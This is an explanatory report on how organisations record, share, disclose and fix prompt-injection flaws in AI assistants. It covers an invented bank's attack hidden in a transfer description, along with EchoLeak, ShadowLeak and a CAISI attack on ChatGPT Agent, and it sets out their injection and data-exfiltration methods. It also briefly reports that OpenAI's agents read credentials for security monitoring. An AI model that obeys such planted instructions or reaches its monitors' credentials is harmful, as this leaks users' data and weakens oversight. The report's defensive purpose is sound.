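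People can still choose different numbers for the same attack. The two-cent attack also fits AML.T0051.002, which covers injections triggered by a user's action, because nothing happens until the customer asks about recent transactions. Someone who looked only at the false login request might file it under phishing, AML.T0052. An analyst who searches for the parent number, AML.T0051, will find reports of both kinds of injection but not the one filed under phishing.

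The catalogue also changes. One technique was called "LLM Plugin Compromise" in the 2024 edition, according to a breakdown by dogesec, a small threat-intelligence company, and is now called "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE has moved to monthly releases, and the latest phase of one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). Records should therefore include the technique's number and the catalogue's edition as well as the technique's name. MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, ATT&CK, gained its own AI-focused techniques in October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so the bank also has to decide which catalogue to use where they overlap.

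The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) standardises the fields of a security event, such as the time, account and action. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* reports that CrowdStrike can send and accept OCSF data and that Palo Alto Networks can forward logs in it. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* claims, without giving measurements, that connecting a new log source can take hours instead of weeks. Its author led the founding of OCSF and runs AWS services that depend on it.

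**OpenTelemetry** records what software does while handling a request. A trace of the two-cent attack would link the customer's question, the transaction lookup, the model's reply and the guardrail's result under one ID. The SOC could copy that ID into its OCSF event and use it to find the conversation behind an alert. However, Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the part of OpenTelemetry that covers generative AI still had no official release on August 21, so field names may change.

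**STIX** is a format for exchanging information about threats. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 from CTI TC approved as a Committee Specification* lists its uses as joint analysis, automated exchange and automated detection and response. STIX has no built-in object for a prompt, so dogesec adds a custom object for the text, an indicator that matches it and a link from the indicator to an ATLAS technique. The indicator in the example matches only the exact wording, so a reworded prompt would evade it, as it would evade the hashes described earlier. STIX also allows patterns that match similar text, but they will not catch every paraphrase. Software that doesn't recognise the custom object may ignore it.

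### One finding in these formats

An abridged OCSF record of the bank's transfer finding, without the required timestamps and most of the codes, might look like this:

```
{
  "class_name": "Vulnerability Finding",
  "severity": "High",
  "finding_info": {
    "uid": "RT-0142",
    "title": "False login request via transfer description",
    "attacks": [{
      "version": "2026.07",
      "technique": {"uid": "AML.T0051"},
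      "sub_technique": {"uid": "AML.T0051.001"}
    }]
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "model": "assistant-model-4",
    "system_prompt": "v31",
    "successes": 6,
    "attempts": 50,
    "trace_id": "7c1e..."
  }
}
```

The ATLAS number has a standard field, because OCSF's standard description of an attack accepts ATLAS techniques. According to Tenzir's documentation, several kinds of finding can include that description. The last five facts are under "unmapped", OCSF's container for anything without a standard field. The engineer who could not reproduce the attack needed four of these five facts, but his guardrail tool will not check for them there unless someone at the bank has configured it to.

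In OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a customer-service agent's database query has standard fields for the agent's name and the service it called, but not for the model or the query itself. OCSF 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for the model and the message. According to lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, an independent rendering of the schema, these fields apply to records of API calls, database activity and running programs. There is therefore a standard field for the model in the log of an attack, but not in the red team's report of the same attack.

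| Fact about the transfer finding | Where it can go | What the bank must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | ATLAS number, in OCSF or STIX | Which number to use when several fit |
| Attack text | Custom STIX object | Whether the receiving tool can read it |
| Sequence of events | OpenTelemetry trace | What to do when field names change |
| Model version | OCSF log of the attack | How to link the log to the finding |
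| Success rate | The bank's own field | What counts as a success |
| Guardrail coverage | The bank's own inventory | Who keeps it up to date |

Suppliers' existing labels also have to fit. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security* describes logs with an incident subtype called "Prompt Injection". A translator can turn that into AML.T0051, but the label alone does not show whether the text came from the customer or from a transfer, and that determines which team has to act.

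### Red Hat's pipeline

Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has connected an attack scanner to a guardrail on its OpenShift AI platform. The scanner, Garak, and the guardrail software, NeMo Guardrails, are both open-source projects from NVIDIA. As Red Hat describes the process, a single request to a program called EvalHub starts the whole run:

1. A data generator writes test requests in several categories of harm.
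2. The scanner turns them into increasingly complex jailbreaks and sends them to the model.
3. The run measures how well the guardrail protects against them.

Red Hat (2026) made the guardrail generally available in version 3.4 of the platform. The testing part, which builds on Red Hat's purchase of Chatterbox Labs, was only a technology preview in that release.

A related open-source connector, Open Data Hub's *TrustyAI Garak*, lets an engineer specify which guardrails screen inputs and which screen outputs. It reports the number of attacks, the number that succeeded and the success rate. The bank could run the same attacks with the guardrail on and off. If 120 of 1,000 succeed against the model alone and 30 succeed with the guardrail, the guardrail has cut successful attacks by three-quarters. The engineer also gets a file of attacks to rerun, which is more useful than the screenshot in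 the transfer example.

Red Hat's May 2026 demonstration, *Guardrails and Evaluations Closed Loop AI Security* (2026), does not fully close the loop by the standard of Sangfor's system, because the automated run ends with a measurement and an engineer has to change the guardrail. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) takes engineers through that work with three configurations for stopping prompt injection, and Geada's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) covers testing a configuration on large public datasets. The manual step adds waiting time, but it also lets a person reject a bad rule.

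The bank would need to add two tests. One is for false alarms, since a guardrail that blocked every message would get a perfect score against attacks. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports an experiment in which Garak attacked several guardrail set-ups. Combining conversation rules with content checks protected the model best, but the experiment did not test whether the guardrails also blocked legitimate requests.

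The other test has to follow the same route as the attack. A scanner that sends messages straight to the model bypasses the transaction lookup, so it could give the assistant a good score while the two-cent attack still worked. The bank would have to write its own test that makes a small transfer and then asks the assistant about recent transactions.

Red Hat's customers have a choice of tools, because F5 offers its own red-teaming tool and guardrail for the same platform. They can use one company's scanner to test another's guardrail. This matters because engineers who adjust a guardrail until it passes one scanner's attacks may learn little about other attacks, a problem that also appeared in *RvB*.

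### Why keep controls apart

Two controls protect much better than one if they miss different attacks. Suppose the bank's guardrail and its permission checks each miss a fraction *p* of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The fraction that gets through is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10 per cent and the misses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If *ρ* is 0.5, the figure is 5.5 per cent. If the two always miss the same attacks, it is 10 per cent, and the second control adds nothing.

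Controls that use the same model are likely to miss the same attacks. If the bank's guardrail and its monitoring tool are both versions of one small language model, a disguised attack that gets past the guardrail will often get past the monitor too. A permission check in the account software doesn't read the text, so rewording an attack won't get it past the check.

To estimate the correlation, the bank has to test each control alone, which is difficult when the model refuses most attacks before they reach the other controls. DevConf.US's *Red Teaming AI Agents on OpenShift* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes tests that used a Qwen model altered so that it never refused, leaving only the surrounding infrastructure to stop attacks. The testers wrote 15 tests in six categories, including stealing credentials and escaping the sandbox. The bank could do the same and compare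 which attacks each control missed.

Shared credentials are a more direct cause of tools failing together. If one administrator account controls the scanner, the logs and the guardrail, an intruder who steals it can switch off the guardrail and then delete the logs of it. OpenAI's agents came close to this in July when they read credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI has since recommended independent controls.

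Keeping controls separate has drawbacks even when it works. If two independent guardrails each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless messages, together they block about 2 per cent. The bank pays two suppliers and trains staff on two systems. Separate teams may also fail to share what they know, as happened at OpenAI before the July 5 repairs.

### The store of open findings

A shared record of open findings contains working attacks on the bank and instructions for carrying them out. In 2015 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, disclosed that an attacker had broken into a privileged account on its bug tracker, Bugzilla, and read restricted security reports. Mozilla believed the attacker had used one of those reports to attack Firefox users. The account's owner had used the same password on another website that was breached.

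For that reason the bank shouldn't give everyone the whole record. Most people need only the finding's number, severity, owner and status. The bank could keep the attack text in a separate store that only the red team, the guardrail engineers and the investigators can open, and raise an alert if anyone reads many findings in a short time. An engineer brought in late may then have to wait for access to some of the context that makes the record useful.

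If the SOC uses an AI assistant to sort tickets, the assistant may follow a prompt injection recorded in one of them. MITRE lists ticketing systems among the places where attackers can plant instructions for a model to read later. A red teamer could cause the same problem by accident by including the attack in a ticket. Tickets should therefore link to the attack text instead of including it, and the assistant shouldn't have permission to open the link.

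### Who the red team answers to

A red team that reports to the owner of a guardrail has reasons to test it less aggressively. The owner may set the team's budget, decide which attacks are in scope and argue about severity before anyone else sees the report. Even an accurate report can be misleading if the scope is too narrow. For example, if the team tests only direct messages because the owner considers transaction data another department's problem, it will miss the two-cent attack.

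A supplier that sells both a scanner and a guardrail can be biased towards reporting too many failures before the sale, when they help to sell the guardrail, and too few afterwards, when they make it look bad. The bank can check the supplier's results by occasionally having someone else attack the system.

It helps if the red team reports to the head of risk, or to someone else who doesn't run the guardrail. The guardrail's owner can correct factual mistakes and add a reply, but the red team's rating stays in the record unless the head of risk changes it and gives a reason. Even with separate reporting, the red team needs to know the guardrail's settings, or it will waste time on attacks the guardrail was never meant to stop.

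### Sharing facts without sharing failures

To check whether its arrangement shares more than information, the bank can ask what would happen if each shared part broke, leaked or contained false data. The table compares a platform run from one administrator account with separate tools that copy their records to a common store. Each separate tool can add records to the store, but the store cannot change a tool's settings.

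| Failure | One platform, one administrator account | Separate tools that copy records to a store |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals an administrator's credentials | Testing, monitoring and blocking are all at risk | One tool is at risk |
| The shared system goes offline | The guardrail may stop too | The guardrail keeps its last tested rules |
| Someone adds a false finding | A bad rule may go live automatically | The rule must first pass the guardrail team's tests |
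| An attacker reads the open findings | The attacker learns how to attack the bank | The attacker learns how to attack the bank |

Suppose each administrator account has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year. If one account runs all three controls, the chance of losing all three is 2 per cent. With three independent accounts, the chance of losing at least one control rises to about 5.9 per cent, but the chance of losing all three falls to 0.0008 per cent. The bank would have more small incidents but far fewer disastrous ones. But if staff open all three accounts through the same single sign-on system, an attacker who takes over that system gets all three controls, and buying from three suppliers makes little difference.

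So the bank can avoid most shared failures, but not all. Attackers would have reason to steal any useful store of open findings, and false information can spread through it even if the tools have separate credentials, much as bad repairs spread in the KernelBench experiment.

The hardest choice is whether to let the scanner's findings change the guardrail automatically. Doing so can shorten the known window, but an attacker who controls the scanner then controls the guardrail as well. As a compromise, the scanner could propose a rule, and the guardrail's own system could test it on stored attacks and ordinary messages before accepting it. The scanner's credentials should not allow it to delete rules or skip the tests. If the tests take an hour, the bank's fix arrives an hour later, but the guardrail stays largely independent of the scanner.

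A small bank could reasonably buy its scanner and guardrail as one platform, but keep the permission checks in its account software, store a copy of the logs where the platform's administrator cannot delete it, and have another company test the system each year. A developer whose models could do severe harm has more reason to pay for separate controls throughout.

### Joint exercises, outside testers and incident leads

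People can share context without connecting any software. In purple teaming, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work through attacks together. The red teamer makes one attempt, and everyone checks what the guardrail did, what the logs recorded and whether an alert reached the SOC. They then change something and try again.

In the transfer example, it took seven days with separate tools to reproduce the attack, check for live use and find the right team. A joint session with the red teamer, the SOC analyst, the guardrail engineer and someone from the lookup team could probably do all three in an afternoon. The analyst would also learn that the assistant reads transfer descriptions, which would help her recognise later alerts. The two-day wait for the head of payments would remain unless he or she also attended.

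MITRE has been preparing material for such sessions. Cunningham and Dotter describe scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the team choose the model. They also describe plans to connect the scenarios to Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers. Several banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, took part in the project.

Purple teaming is a poor test of whether defenders would notice a real attack, because they know the exercise is coming. It also takes several people away from other work at once. Red teamers who spend every week with the guardrail's engineers may also become reluctant to embarrass them. The bank could run joint sessions every quarter and an unannounced attack once a year.

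Outside testers who work inside the organisation for a few weeks can combine detailed access with some independence. They can read settings and talk to engineers, and their careers do not depend on the guardrail's owner. In 2026 METR ran such exercises on the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI and found gaps that the companies have since partly closed. The host still has some influence, since it usually decides what the testers may see and publish, and may decide whether to invite them back. The testers' knowledge is also lost when they leave unless they record it where staff will find it.

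Once a finding becomes urgent, a single incident lead can hear from every team and decide which of them acts, though the lead doesn't look for vulnerabilities. If the lead is absent or wrong, every team may wait for the same person or make the same mistake, so the bank needs a deputy and a way for staff to challenge a decision. The lead should be able to read all the relevant records but doesn't need an administrator's password for any of the tools.

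## When finder, developer and operator are different organisations

The invented bank can put its red teamer, engineers and SOC analysts in one room. That is rarely possible when an outsider finds the vulnerability, one company trained the model, another built the application and thousands of others use it. For example, in early 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, used a model that OpenAI had developed. Microsoft built and ran the application, and each customer decided which staff could use it.

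### What each organisation can see and change

| | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Replies to its own test accounts | Nothing, except by reporting or publishing |
| Model developer | The model's training and tests, and traffic on its own service | The model, and the safeguards on that service |
| Application maker | The system prompt, tools, guardrails and logs | All of these, and the choice of model |
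| Operator | Its own users, data and losses | Who has access, what data the assistant can reach, and whether to keep using it |

A researcher can prove that an attack works but usually can't tell whether criminals are using it, because the companies that run the service hold the logs. An operator may notice the harm first, perhaps through a customer's complaint, but be unable to trace it to a prompt. One company can fill several roles. The invented bank built its own assistant, so it is both application maker and operator.

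A company that hosts the whole application can fix it for every customer at once. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, a notice about a later Copilot flaw, states that Microsoft has already fully mitigated the vulnerability and that users do not need to do anything.

A model developer's fix may not reach everyone who uses the model. Many applications call a specific dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly, and they keep the weakness until someone switches them to the repaired version. A company that has downloaded a model or retrained its own copy has to repair that copy itself. If the developer makes the repair in its own chat product, for example by checking web links before the model opens them, it doesn't protect other companies' applications.

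Suppose 100 banks license a model, and its developer releases a repaired version ten days after a researcher reports a vulnerability. Sixty banks receive it automatically. Thirty use a dated version and spend another 30 days testing before they switch, and ten have retrained copies that take another 90 days to rebuild. The developer can truthfully report a repair time of ten days, but the average bank is exposed for 28 days after the report, and the slowest ten are exposed for 100 days.

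### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could steal a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. An attacker emailed an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files. It then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive data from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

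Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed links written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams address, could forward requests to the attacker's server.

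The researchers worked for Aim Security, which sells guardrails. Its co-founder, Adir Gruss, gave most of the dates below in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim found the vulnerability in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Aim published its findings on June 11, after Microsoft told it the repair was complete. *CVE-2025-32711* (GCVE, 2025), which reproduces Microsoft's public record of the flaw, shows that Microsoft reserved an identification number on April 9 but does not give a date for the completed fix.

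Gruss called five months very long for a repair of this kind. He said the vulnerability was new and that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. This is unusually direct testimony that missing context left a known vulnerability unfixed for longer, but it comes from the finder, and Microsoft's statement to Goldman did not discuss the delay. Gruss did not say how many weeks it took to find and brief the right people. The failed attempt in April suggests that the repair was also technically difficult.

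Customers could do little in the meantime. According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. Customers could have stopped using Copilot, but only if someone had told them about the flaw. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT

The security company Radware found a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. If the user had connected Gmail and asked the agent to research the day's messages, it read the instructions, copied personal details from another email and sent them to the attacker's website.

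In EchoLeak the data left through the employee's browser, where the employer might have seen it, but in ShadowLeak it left from OpenAI's servers, where the employer's network monitoring could not detect it. To reconstruct a ShadowLeak theft, an investigator would have needed both the malicious email, which the employer held, and the record of the web request, which OpenAI held.

Radware reported the vulnerability on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware supplied a more reliable version of the attack that same day. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged and closed the report on September 3. Radware published its findings later that month.

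The repair took six to seven weeks, while Radware waited 11 weeks for an answer. Bugcrowd's hand-off accounts for one day of that. Radware gives no reason for the rest, so the delay could have come from a queue, a difficult fix or a long test before release. The four weeks of silence after the fix didn't leave users exposed, but during that time Radware didn't know it should retest.

The same researcher soon found another way to make ChatGPT leak data from connected services. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that he submitted it in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. As with Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak, blocking one form of the attack had not removed the wider weakness.

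### A repair in one business day

OpenAI dealt much faster with a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and browse the web for its user. CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought that OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers.) CAISI then built an attack that combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection and worked about half the time. The attack could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business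 day.

| Case | Reported | Mitigated | Published | Report to mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | First attempt in April, complete by June 11 | June 11, 2025 | Up to five months |
| ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August | September 2025 | Six to seven weeks |
| Radware's follow-up | September 2025 | Mid-December | January 8, 2026 | About three months |
| ChatGPT Agent | Date not given | Within one business day | September 12, 2025 | One business day |

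OpenAI does not explain the speed, but one likely reason is that CAISI already had a working relationship with the company. CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent and studied how the system was built, so its report probably needed less checking and went straight to people who could act on it. Radware reported through a channel open to anyone, where staff must first separate real findings from mistaken ones.

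The type of flaw may have mattered as much. CAISI's attack needed every step to work, and some steps relied on ordinary software bugs that a programmer could fix without solving prompt injection. In ShadowLeak, the agent used its normal browsing tool to open an address the attacker had chosen, and a repair had to stop that without breaking legitimate research. EchoLeak also depended on ordinary software bugs, though, and still took months to fix.

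OpenAI also chose this example for a post about the benefits of working with governments, where a slow repair would have been less likely to appear. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to OpenAI's post for details, so the one-day figure comes from OpenAI.

The same post describes a longer exchange with the UK AI Security Institute, which tested safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't report how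 long the repairs took.

Close contact can also reveal problems that cannot be fixed quickly. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

To separate these explanations, a developer could publish the dates on which it received each report, confirmed it and mitigated the flaw, grouped by channel and type of flaw. If prompt injections reported by government testers took as long to fix as those reported through Bugcrowd, the developer's relationship with the testers would not be the main reason for the one-day repair.

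### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

Aim, Radware and CAISI practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately and delays publication while the vendor prepares a fix. Many finders set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the vendor can't postpone the repair indefinitely. Publishing too early gives attackers the method, but waiting too long leaves customers unaware of a risk they might have avoided by disconnecting their email.

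A strict 90-day deadline would have worked badly for EchoLeak. Counted from the January report, it would have expired in April or on 1 May, and Aim would have published just as Microsoft was making its first, incomplete attempt at a fix. Some finders do publish before a fix. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory about instructions planted in web pages, notes that no solution had yet been deployed.

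A few failed attacks don't prove that an AI vulnerability is gone, so the finder and vendor could agree at the outset on which test result will end the wait, such as 300 failed attempts with the original attack and 300 with reworded versions.

A bug bounty attracts more researchers, but its rules determine which findings they submit, and a programme written for conventional bugs may exclude a jailbreak or a pattern of harmful advice. OpenAI directs outside reports to Bugcrowd and lists an email address. Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a model's safeguards often breaks the terms of use.

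Longpre and colleagues addressed these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They made three recommendations:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including those outside conventional security, and promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith.
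- A shared coordination centre should send each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw may affect.

The form has the best support, because reports with set fields were much more complete in Dang and colleagues' study. The coordination centre would address a gap left by bounties and disclosure to a single company. A jailbreak found in one model often works on others, and the finder may not know whom to tell. Aim, for instance, thought EchoLeak's method might work on other companies' agents and hoped that publication would prompt those companies to check. With a centre, they could have started checking in January, but the centre would also have held a working attack on Copilot for five months and sent it to Microsoft's competitors.

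### Bodies that pass warnings between companies

Companies in some industries warn one another about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that usually serves a single industry. Banks have had one since 1999. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC the same year.

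Many companies want more information sharing. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises submissions to a US government consultation. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for software flaws, and the Agentic Futures Initiative proposed sharing through ISACs. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A company whose staff don't classify such an event as an incident may never warn others.

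No published evidence seems to show that these bodies shorten the exposure window for AI vulnerabilities. A useful study would record when each member received a warning and when its mitigation took effect, then compare the results with those of similar companies outside the body. The website-cleanup experiments described earlier suggest that detailed warnings would help more than brief ones. But recipients in those experiments could follow the instructions directly, whereas a bank that receives another bank's jailbreak has to test whether it works against its own system prompt and guardrail. A common data format would help the warning arrive sooner but would not make that test faster.

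Direct contact can work without a standing body, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged information in July 2026. Large finders also set their own rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software. Its staff first check whether OpenAI uses the affected product, so a large finder like OpenAI can protect itself before most other users hear of the flaw. In some circumstances, OpenAI may also inform CISA or other response teams without the vendor's consent. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* predicts that the company's models will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair. If so, more flaws will be secret at any one time, and they will stay secret for longer.

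### When a rumour is enough

Secrecy delays attacks only while attackers can't find the flaw themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw involved. The maintainer's AI agents found an exploit that he could have used well before the public patch. Willison, commenting on the case, thought such speed was incompatible with open-source embargoes, the agreed periods of silence before a patch. The maintainer is one expert describing his own experience, and he doesn't say how often a similar hint would fail to lead to an exploit. However, his account fits the laboratory results in which models turned public patches into working attacks within hours.

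AI vulnerabilities may spread by rumour even more easily than software bugs. Exploiting a software bug takes precise knowledge of the code, but someone who hears a phrase like "instructions in the transfer description" knows almost all they need to carry out the two-cent attack.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested an embargo under these conditions. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and the two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how Calif, a security company, found them with OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, during a programme to secure widely used software. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives the dates for the more serious flaw:

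| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | Finders' report opened |
| September 25 | Proposed fix opened for review |
| October 18 | Fix completed |
| October 20 | News of the flaws leaked |
| October 21 | Patch released, a day earlier than planned |

The fix changed 390 files, so work on it probably took up much of the 55 days. The leak came two days after the fix was ready. An anonymous post appeared and disappeared, screenshots of an attack tool circulated, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

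The leak showed attackers where to look but gave defenders poor instructions. The most repeated advice was to turn off a setting for tracking uploads, but Daubois points out that this setting concerned the other, less discussed flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the stopgap that the PHP team put first for the more serious one. An administrator who followed the rumour could have wrongly believed a server was safe. Once details of a flaw have leaked, publishing the correct stopgap immediately may therefore help defenders more than continued silence.

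It is unclear how much the leak helped attackers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records the first suspicious request to its decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch, on the day of the leak. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports attempts from October 17, three days before the leak. Both reports can be right, because OffSeq sees only traffic to its own decoys. If the earlier attempts were real attacks, someone had found the flaw independently or heard about it before the public did. Arghire adds that mass activity began shortly after the patch came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The leak may not have caused that surge, since attackers can also find a flaw by studying its patch.

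The 55 days also understate how long people had known of the problem. According to Calif, someone reported a related and seemingly harmless memory error to PHP in 2020. A professional audit found the same error in 2024, but nobody had proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it stayed unfixed. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small group of maintainers had known of it. Calif's researchers recognised the danger within days partly because they knew of a similar 2004 attack on PHP. That attack and the 2020 report were both public, but nobody had connected them.

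### How widely to share before a fix

A vulnerability is more likely to leak during an embargo if more organisations know about it. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 10 per cent when ten organisations know and 39 per cent when 50 do.

Suppose 1,000 banks use a vulnerable assistant, and its developer could warn 50 of them 20 days before the fix, allowing them to contain the vulnerability completely. If attackers rarely know the method and each bank faces one attack every ten days, the warning prevents 100 attacks. But suppose the warning has about a 40% chance of leaking, and a leak would bring one extra attack a day against each of the other 950 banks for two days, until an emergency release. The warning would then cause about 750 extra attacks on average, so the developer should not give it.

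The answer changes if criminals already use the method and each bank faces one attack a day. The same warning then prevents 1,000 attacks, while the expected harm from sharing it stays the same. Evidence of such attacks is therefore a good reason to share a warning more widely, and operators and whoever holds the logs are most likely to have that evidence. The maker can also limit the harm by sending a containment measure without describing the attack, for instance by telling banks to withhold transfer descriptions, though even that gives a clever agent a hint.

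### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some laws now require reports to the authorities, whatever the companies would prefer. The main deadlines for AI developers and software makers are:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
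| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report 14 days after a mitigation is available |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The same | A severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
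| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties on September 11, 2026. Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most uses. Article 73 may bind few companies before those rules apply.

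Where Article 73 does apply, the provider has at most 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (roughly, the operator) becomes aware of it. If a bank took ten days to tell its supplier, the supplier might have only five left. The Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately.

Even if all these laws had been in force when the finders discovered EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, none would clearly have required a report of either. A serious incident under the AI Act involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. The Act also covers online services only when they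 form part of a product. SB 53 covers events such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone.

The invented bank's customer-service assistant would probably not count as high-risk either, although an AI system that assessed customers' creditworthiness would. If the bank operated in the EU, its tightest deadline would come from DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. DORA requires a bank to report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Staff would struggle to work out which notification rules apply in four hours, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend doing this for each AI system in the first 30 days of preparing for incidents.

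A duty to report is different from a duty to mitigate. Suppose a software maker learns on day 0 that criminals are exploiting a vulnerability and has a fix on day 100. Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, it must send a warning by day 1, a fuller notice by day 3 and a final report by day 114. The maker could meet all three deadlines even though the vulnerability went unfixed for 100 days. The Act also requires makers to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", but that duty starts only in December 2027 and has no fixed number of days.

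Article 14 also requires the maker to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how they can reduce the risk. This could shorten the exposure more than reporting to the authorities does, because an operator that knows about the vulnerability can disconnect the data or switch off the feature. The authorities accumulate details of vulnerabilities that have no fix, which makes their records a target for attackers. The Act allows a national response team to delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries if there are security reasons to do so.

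The AI Act comes closer to combining the duties to report and repair. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but sets no deadline for repairs.

An operator can fill some of the gap by contract. The bank could require its suppliers to tell it within a day of confirming any vulnerability that exposes its customers' data, provide a way to contain it, and agree a repair deadline for each level of severity. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small one will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and should find out before signing whether it can disconnect its own data without the supplier's help.
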